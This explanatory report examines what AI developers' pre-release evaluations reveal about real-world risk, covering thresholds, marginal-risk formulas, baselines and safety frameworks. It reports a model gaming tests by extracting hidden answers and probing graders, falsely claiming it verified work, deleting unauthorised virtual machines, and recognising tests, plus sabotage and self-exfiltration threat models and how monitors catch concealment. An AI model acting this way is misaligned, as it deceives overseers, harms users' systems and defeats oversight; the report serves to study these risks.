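# What an AI developer's own evaluations can and cannot show about the world outside the company

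## What developers test before release and what lies outside the test

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test the abilities, behaviour and safeguards of their new general-purpose AI models before the public can use them, a process called pre-release evaluation. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions, and with access to other software it can carry out long tasks as an "agent". The test results help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom and under what limits.

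The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments partly base highly consequential decisions on pre-release tests. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that the results of these tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. Even a perfect prediction of behaviour would not show what the release does to the world, because that depends on people and systems the developer does not control. *Under the radar* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024), a study that drew on 16 expert interviews, concluded that model safety "cannot be tested in a vacuum". An assessor also has to consider the users, the interface, the tools the model can use and the setting.

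### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

Ability evaluations measure what a model can do. A common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored so that models can be compared. The score depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Testers often place the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also choose which checkpoint, or version of the model saved during training, to test, and the developer may later release a different one.

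Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do, for example whether it lies to users or exceeds its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its programming agent. The new model, Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol.

Safeguard evaluations test the measures that limit harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming for these evaluations, with people or automated systems acting as attackers. A red team may look for a "jailbreak", a request worded to get round the model's restrictions, or try "prompt injection", which hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. If a red team finds nothing, that does not show that the risk is low, because testers with little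 time or access often miss flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports all three kinds of result, and any one of them would mislead a reader who did not have the other two. On ability, the model matched or beat two of Anthropic's other leading models in every cybersecurity test in the card. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. With the safeguards in place, Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

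The developer's own staff do much of the testing before a release. Outside evaluators, which the developer neither owns nor governs, do some of it. They include specialist nonprofits and government institutes. They bring expertise that a company may lack, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an evaluator who says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In a newer arrangement, an embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

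### From a test result to a release decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about the results. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The work behind a framework usually involves a threat model, a stated path from someone's use of a model, or the model's own action, to a harm. For example, a criminal group might use a model to write malware and convincing emails, then use them to extort money from small firms. The developer tests for the abilities that the path requires and compares the results with thresholds. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards its framework sets for that level.

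OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the levels High and Critical. According to its *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI treated three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement, and fitted safeguards to each model's profile. GPT-6 Astra later reached Critical in cybersecurity after weeks of testing, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first externally released OpenAI model to do so.

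OpenAI released all of these models. Crossing a threshold changed the terms of their release but did not prevent it. Anthropic has varied the terms further. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. Developers may test, repair and retest a model several times before deciding how to release it.

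The developer then publishes a system card, a report that accompanies the model and gives its test results and safeguards. Cards now cover a wide range of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, hallucination and whether the model obeys restrictions. But NPR found that companies can give little detail about how they reached their results.

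Thresholds also leave developers room for judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post about a recent Anthropic card, thezvi complains that the company gathers data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides whether they have gone up enough, which makes borderline decisions "a function of vibes". thezvi grants that most of these decisions turn out well. Still, according to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

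### Other actors and the deployment ecosystem

A released model operates among users, other models, software tools, other agents, hosting firms and institutions. Much of this environment consists of parties the developer does not control, including rival developers, attackers, defenders, customers and governments. These parties matter, for example, when a model can find software flaws.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. The testers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, and gave the model a short prompt that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might break, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack if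 it found something. To spread the search, the testers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then ran many copies on different files. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

Given flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (code that turns a flaw into an attack), while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

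These facts about the model don't establish whether access to it would lead to more successful attacks. That depended heavily on how quickly maintainers could fix flaws and users could install the fixes, since over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it published. It also depended on how soon attackers could get comparable help elsewhere. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could start securing important systems before similar models spread. The value of that head start depends on how fast rival developers move, which no test of Mythos Preview could measure.

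Outsiders soon disputed how large the lead was. Fort, whose firm sells AI security tools, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, recovered much of the same analysis. But the firm had given the models the relevant code in isolation, and the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that this is a much easier task than the one Mythos Preview faced. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* adds that Fort's test and a second replication attempt both left open whether Mythos Preview was better at building usable exploits. The two sides disagree about how much attackers could already do without the new model, and any estimate of added harm depends on this.

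### A formula for added harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of actors who try it, the attempts each actor makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The first two multiplied together give total attempts. A simple way to isolate what one new model adds is to look at the change in the chance of success:

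> Added misuse harm = the sum, over groups of actors, of attempts × [chance of success with the new model and everything else available − chance of success with everything else alone] × damage per success

The sum has a separate term for each group of attackers because a model may help an amateur a lot and a state agency very little, or the reverse. Across nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that no one kind of attacker consistently gained more than the others.

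*Attempts* counts every try by a group in a given period, including the failures.

*Chance of success with the new model and everything else available* describes the world after release. Safeguards lower it when they block a request, and defenders lower it when they use the same model to repair their systems. If defenders gain more than attackers, the bracket becomes negative and the release reduces harm.

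*Chance of success with everything else alone* is the chance that the same group would succeed using only search engines, hired experts, ordinary hacking tools and the other AI models within its reach. The difference between the two chances is a form of uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than without it. The resulting harm is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline. That baseline may be a world without modern AI or, as in this formula, a world that already includes other models.

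*Damage per success* can be in money, lives or any other unit, so long as it stays the same throughout the sum.

Suppose a group of criminals attempts 1,000 attacks a year, each success costs the victim $50,000, and a new model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%. The model then adds ten successful attacks and $500,000 of harm a year. If a rival's open-weight model had already raised the chance to 2.9%, the new model would add one successful attack and $50,000 of harm, although its test scores would be the same.

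The simple form holds attempts and damage fixed, although a release can change both. A cheap and capable model may draw in new attackers, let existing ones work faster, or bring richer targets within reach. If attempts in the example doubled to 2,000 while the chance of success rose to 3%, successful attacks would go from 20 to 60, and the added harm would be $2 million, four times the first estimate. The fuller calculation multiplies attempts, chance and damage with the release, then subtracts the product of the same three without it. Murray and colleagues found that none of their four factors dominated the increase in risk. They distinguish "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims), and a test that measures only the chance of success misses the last two.

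Accidents need a different formula, since nobody is attempting to cause them:

> Accident harm = exposures × failure rate × damage per failure

An exposure is an occasion when the model could fail in the relevant way, such as a task in which an agent can delete a customer's files. The failure rate is the share of exposures in which the model fails. Even a very low rate can matter at scale. At one failure per million tasks, a model that performs 100 million tasks a year will fail about 100 times. A simulation of 54,000 tasks would still have about a 95% chance of showing no failures. This formula gives total harm. To find the harm the model adds, one would subtract the harm from failures by whatever person or system would otherwise have done the work.

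### Which terms a developer can know

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates the information a developer can gather through its own testing from the information it gets through third-party testers or outside use. Under a similar division of the two formulas, the developer has direct measurements of only a small part of what it needs.

| Term | What the developer measures directly | What it estimates through a proxy | What it must learn from others |
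|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the new model | Scores on set tasks; how often safeguards stop its testers | Real attackers' success, from benchmarks and from trials with people | Attackers' skill and persistence; the state of their targets' defences |
| Chance of success without it | Scores of its own older models and of rival models open to it | What attackers achieve with those models and ordinary tools | Rivals' unreleased models; attackers' private tools |
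| Attempts | Misuse it detects on its own service, after release | Future attacks, from past cases and expert judgement | Attacks through other services |
| Damage per success or failure | Very little | Typical losses, from past cases | Actual losses of victims |
| Exposures | Tasks on its own servers, after release | Future use, from the use of earlier models | Use through hosting firms and customers' products |
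| Failure rate | Failures in its tests | Failures in real work, from simulated tasks | Failures inside customers' systems |

Before release, developers rely heavily on the proxies in the middle column, which can be weak. Murray and colleagues call ability tests an imperfect proxy for risk. To estimate risk from test scores, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to judge, over two rounds, how given benchmark scores would change each factor in one attack scenario. The experts' answers varied much more for numbers of actors, numbers of attempts and damage, the factors furthest from the developer's own tests, than for chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) recommends that evaluators study how attackers actually behave and whether AI would cut their costs, since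 both affect whether attackers adopt it. It also recommends that researchers who do not assess real-world impact say clearly that their findings concern technical ability only.

Some of what the right-hand column lists is unknown only because nobody collects or shares the data. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a few developers publish anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure remains limited and incident databases depend on voluntary reports. Better reporting by hosting firms, customers and victims would replace some guesses about attempts and exposures with counts. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier calls for independent auditing, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

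A developer also cannot test its rivals' secret models. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than those they offer the public, and commercial considerations often keep them from sharing details of their development work. When a developer estimates what attackers will soon be able to do without its own model, it can only make an assumption about the abilities of rivals' secret models and state that assumption openly.

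## Testing the developer's own model

A developer can do more to measure the chance that an attack succeeds with the new model than to measure any other term in the formula for misuse harm. It usually starts by picking a threat model and choosing which checkpoints to test. It then switches off the safeguards, tries to draw out the model's full ability, compares the scores with a threshold, and tests again with the safeguards on. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which covers the models Sol, Terra and Luna, show how one step leads to the next.

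### From a threat model to a threshold

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give "meaningful assistance" to novices who want to create known severe threats. The company reasoned that novices would get stuck mainly on laboratory skills, especially the practical know-how that scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down, so it ran four tests of that know-how. For the Critical level, where the concern is an expert creating a new threat, it ran three tests of protein and DNA design. If OpenAI is wrong about where novices get stuck, good scores on the four know-how tests will be weak evidence about the danger.

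Testing has to start before a model is finished. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that an agent in internal use could already sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol and a "railfree" version, all with the biological content filters off. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, after its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

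Testers switch off the safeguards because a refused question earns no marks, which can make a cautious model seem to know less than it does. On OpenAI's 60-question test of laboratory know-how, an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 83.8%. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on how refusals were counted. Testing a version that does not refuse avoids this ambiguity. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may have to build such a "helpful-only" version specially, since many of them train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time.

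OpenAI took its thresholds for the High level from the scores of human experts:

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 43.5% |
| Practical know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.0% |

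OpenAI based the models' High rating on the three scores above the threshold. It called the rating a precaution and said that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. The models did not reach the threshold on any of the tests for Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework by August 2026.

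Showing that a model falls short of a threshold is harder than showing that it has crossed one. To rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave Sol a large computing budget and set it to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Over several days, Sol found credible memory errors and turned some into partial exploits, but it did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence against a Critical rating. It did not repeat the exercise with Terra and Luna, reasoning that they were weaker on simpler tests and so would also have failed.

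### Why a measured ability is usually a lower bound

Testers can only try some of the ways to use a model, and people who get the model later can try others:

> Best score among the methods the testers tried ≤ best score among all the methods anyone could use

OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on a model's ability because more elicitation might always bring out more. More testing can also change a verdict, as it did for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A score can also overstate ability if the model saw the answers in training or found a way round the task.

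Two scores that Astra received on the same day suggest how much the scaffold matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

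The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it acts, but this explains very little of the gap. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% when both harnesses used maximum effort. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none".

OpenAI had the same problem in July with Sol. The company was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics scored only 7.8% on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to keep working out each game again as it lost the record of its earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on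 the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Even OpenAI, which built Sol, could not tell from the first score how much of the poor result was due to the model.

Because of this gap, a developer's figure can be too high or too low for someone else's scaffold. A customer who connects Astra to a plain agent program may get much less from it than OpenAI does. An outsider may also build a better scaffold than any the developer tried. In a third harness, which let Astra run code, the model wrote its own maze solver and added programs to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

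The right harness therefore depends on the purpose. A tester comparing two companies' models needs to use the same harness for both. A tester judging danger needs the strongest harness available, because an attacker can choose it. Reports of Astra's launch mixed up these uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, and many reports set that figure beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did so. With the same harness for both models, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

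### Three time horizons for one model

Scoring rules can matter as much as scaffolds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

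METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

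METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate passes 270 hours, well outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

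Each scoring rule depends on an assumption about the world outside the test. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody can check once it has taken the shortcut. Counting it as success assumes the shortcut would be acceptable in real work. A firm that accepts an agent's code whenever the automated tests pass could end up with code that passes but does not work, so the lowest figure is the safest guide to what the firm can rely on. A criminal who wants to break into a network sets no such limits on the agent, so some of what METR marked as cheating is useful skill to him.

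METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task both affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI also noticed internally that Sol's tendency to overstep instructions was sometimes stronger when prompts stressed persistence. A customer who writes "do not stop until this is finished" into an agent's instructions may therefore see more of this behaviour than the developer measured.

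### What the developer can see

People who test a model through its public interface see little beyond its answers and actions. The developer also has the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), the training data, the model's written reasoning, the intermediate checkpoints and records of how its staff use the model. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside evaluators into its labs, it offered internal resources including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

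A developer can use its model's weights to train a version that does not refuse requests, or to study the model's internal workings. It can use the training data to check whether test questions leaked into training and whether training rewarded bad behaviour. It can also compare checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared.

A model's reasoning is especially useful for catching misconduct. OpenAI tested automated monitors on Sol, and those that could read its reasoning did substantially better than those given only its actions. In one internal case, Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

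Internal use also exposes the model to real work before its public release. An OpenAI employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it picked three others without asking and ran destructive clean-up on them. OpenAI found that Sol took actions of this severity more often than GPT-5.5 did, both in simulations and in internal use, though still at a low rate. The company warns that these results are a better guide to risk inside OpenAI than outside, because its staff use the model differently from the public.

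Test scores are only one part of such a case. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Someone with access only to the finished model could test the second claim but would struggle to test the others.

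### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI measures a broader habit it calls "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. A second model reads Sol's reasoning and flags cases of metagaming. Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5, and especially in tests with impossible coding tasks. A model may behave well only because it is being tested. Bad behaviour can also mislead, if the model was careless because it wrongly concluded that nothing real was at stake.

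To make the test look like ordinary use, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Its monitor found almost no metagaming in these simulations. To check the method, the company simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's record in actual use. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting finished work.

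Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses, then asked Sol to pick the real record over the simulated one. Sol picked the simulated record 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The monitor can only flag awareness that the model writes down, so OpenAI also tests how well models can control the form of their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is low, but the increase is concerning because a model with more control over its reasoning might be better at hiding its intentions.

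METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and would probably have caught worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle that question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

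### What a clean result proves

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on *p*, the chance before the test that the model has a certain hidden fault, and on the detection rate *r*, the chance that the test reveals the fault if it is there. This assumes that the test never raises a false alarm.

A model can then pass in two ways. Either it has no fault, which has probability 1 − *p*, or it has one that the test missed, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*). The chance that a model which passed still has the fault is the second probability divided by the sum of both:

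> Chance of a fault after a clean test = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

If 50 of 1,000 models have the fault, *p* is 5%. A test with a detection rate of 50% catches 25 of them. The other 975 models pass, and 25 of those, or about 2.6%, are faulty. With a detection rate of 90%, 955 models pass, and five of those, or 0.5%, are faulty.

People who start from different values of *p* will still disagree after the test. Someone who started at 50% would put the chance of a fault at about 9% even after a clean result from the better test.

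Evaluation awareness makes a clean result less informative by lowering *r*, the chance that a test catches a fault that is present. A test might catch 90% of ordinary faults but only 10% of those that a model conceals when it recognises a test. If a concealed fault has a prior chance of 5%, a clean result lowers that chance only to 4.5%. Repeating the test may not help much, because the second test may miss the same faults for the same reason. If two tests each catch half of all faults, two clean results would lower a 5% chance to 1.3% if the tests miss faults independently, but only to 2.6%, the same as one test, if they miss the same faults.

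Developers rarely know *r*. To estimate it, they need to count how many known faults the test finds. OpenAI has a small set of six tasks in which a model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or bad training environments from real experiments, without a hint about what to look for. Even six successes out of six would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as about 61%. The tasks also include only faults that somebody found, which are probably easier to detect than the ones everybody missed.

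### Results with and without safeguards

Once the developer has estimated what the model can do, it turns the safeguards back on and attacks them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts, outside testers and more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Attackers keep inventing methods, so these results are also only a lower bound on the harm a determined attacker could achieve.

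Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both sets of results, because the right decision depends on the combination:

| | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards on | Often complies with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found with safeguards off** | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model |
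| **Dangerous ability found with safeguards off** | May be safe behind a controlled service, if nobody steals the weights or breaks the safeguards | Not ready for any release |

They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused, and measured compliance with 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on ability, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Judged by ability alone, the two would have seemed equally risky to offer to the public. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on ability, so a successful jailbreak of o1 could expose much more, which the refusal results alone would not have shown.

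Bowen and colleagues want developers to test a model both with and without its safeguards. They accept that one good argument can be enough for a single release. If a developer can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, refusals add nothing to the argument that this model is safe. But the next model may have the ability, and the company will then need to know whether its safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues also concede that a version without safeguards is a security risk, so the developer has to guard it carefully.

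### The claim that a good result supports

A good result supports a claim about one model, under the conditions and on the date of the test. METR limited its claims in this way when it evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" for two threat models, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside human control. It also estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. The low-risk finding does not cover bioweapons or extend to a later model with different training or tools.

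The equivalent cybersecurity claim for Sol is that by 26 June 2026, with the harness and computing time OpenAI gave it, the model had not produced a working critical-severity exploit in any of the software projects tested in their standard configurations. A new scaffold, further training or a larger computing budget would call for another test.

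## Choosing what to compare the model with

After measuring its model, a developer still has to choose what to compare it with, and that choice can affect the conclusion more than the measurement does. Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the part the model adds to the chosen baseline.

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has the data to estimate total risk reliably. But a tester can still find out whether people do better with a model than without it.

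Take again the criminals who attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 3% of which would succeed once a new model is out. The absolute figure is 30 successful attacks. How many of these the model adds depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Chance of success in the baseline world | Attacks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1% | 20 |
| The technology of a past year, including early chatbots | 1.5% | 15 |
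| The company's own previous model | 2.4% | 6 |
| The riskiest model now available | 2.9% | 1 |

A company that says its model adds one attack and a critic who says it adds 20 could both be right if they use different baselines. Williams and colleagues also list human performance as a baseline. OpenAI used it when it based its biology thresholds on experts' scores. That comparison shows whether a model can match an expert at a task, but not how many more attacks would succeed with the model's help, because attackers may already have other help.

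### Before and after modern AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) distinguishes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. In the example above, the new model adds 15 or 20 attacks compared with a pre-AI baseline and one compared with a post-AI baseline.

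Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each model could then look like a small and safe step while the combined risk became unacceptable. A post-AI baseline includes models already on the market, so it rises with every risky release, and the risk that release added is left out of all later comparisons.

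They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

### How small increases add up

Suppose attackers succeed in 2% of 1,000 attempts a year. Companies then release five models in a row, and each raises the chance of success by 10% over the one before. Every company has a rule against releasing a model that raises the chance by more than 15% over what is already available.

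| Release | Chance of success | Increase over the last release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.42% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.66% | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 2.93% | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 3.22% | 10% | 61% |

All five models comply with the rule, but together they multiply the chance of success by 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, which means 12 more successful attacks a year. More generally, *n* releases that each raise the chance by a proportion *g* raise it by (1 + *g*)ⁿ − 1 in total. If every company had reached the 15% limit, five releases would have doubled the number of successful attacks.

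If the companies had applied the same limit to the increase from the starting point, the first model would have passed and the second would have failed. This isn't obviously fair to the second company, whose model added about as much as the first. Comparing models with a fixed baseline can show that the total is too high, but not which company should hold back.

Comparing a new model with the company's own previous one gives another result. If five companies take turns releasing models, each company's next model will be 61% above its last one, although most of that increase was already available from the other four companies' models.

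The example leaves out what defenders gain from the same models. It also assumes that a company can measure a 10% increase. In 1,000 attempts, that is the difference between 20 successes and 22, and chance would typically move the count by four or five. A company could easily mistake a 15% increase for no increase, and a limit on each release would not catch it.

### OpenAI's two baselines

OpenAI uses both types of baseline in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. It tracks a type of ability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI calls an outcome net new if the same type of attacker could not achieve it at the same scale and cost using existing tools without frontier AI. It gives tools available as of 2021 as an example.

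OpenAI also uses 2021 as the baseline for its High threshold in biology. It asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available that year, before ChatGPT. For AI self-improvement, however, OpenAI compares a model's effect with what its researchers could do in 2024, when they already had chatbots. Even one company's "pre-AI" comparisons can therefore assume different levels of AI help.

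Because the year is fixed, a rival's release in 2026 can't change whether an OpenAI model counts as High in biology. It can still affect how OpenAI responds to the rating, because the company's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

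This clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and in late September OpenAI was still working out how to codify its newer practices. No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still groups its tests by the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, mainly to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

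In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI expected to update it again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra has since reached that level in cybersecurity, so a clause OpenAI wrote when it had no Critical models now seems to apply to one.

### Anthropic's commitments on competitors

Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

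Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer contains that clause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone. Lowering safeguards used to be an exception to Anthropic's own requirements, but the more ambitious measures are now recommendations, so removing the clause did not simply make the policy stricter.

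An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct changes what Anthropic must do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
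- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

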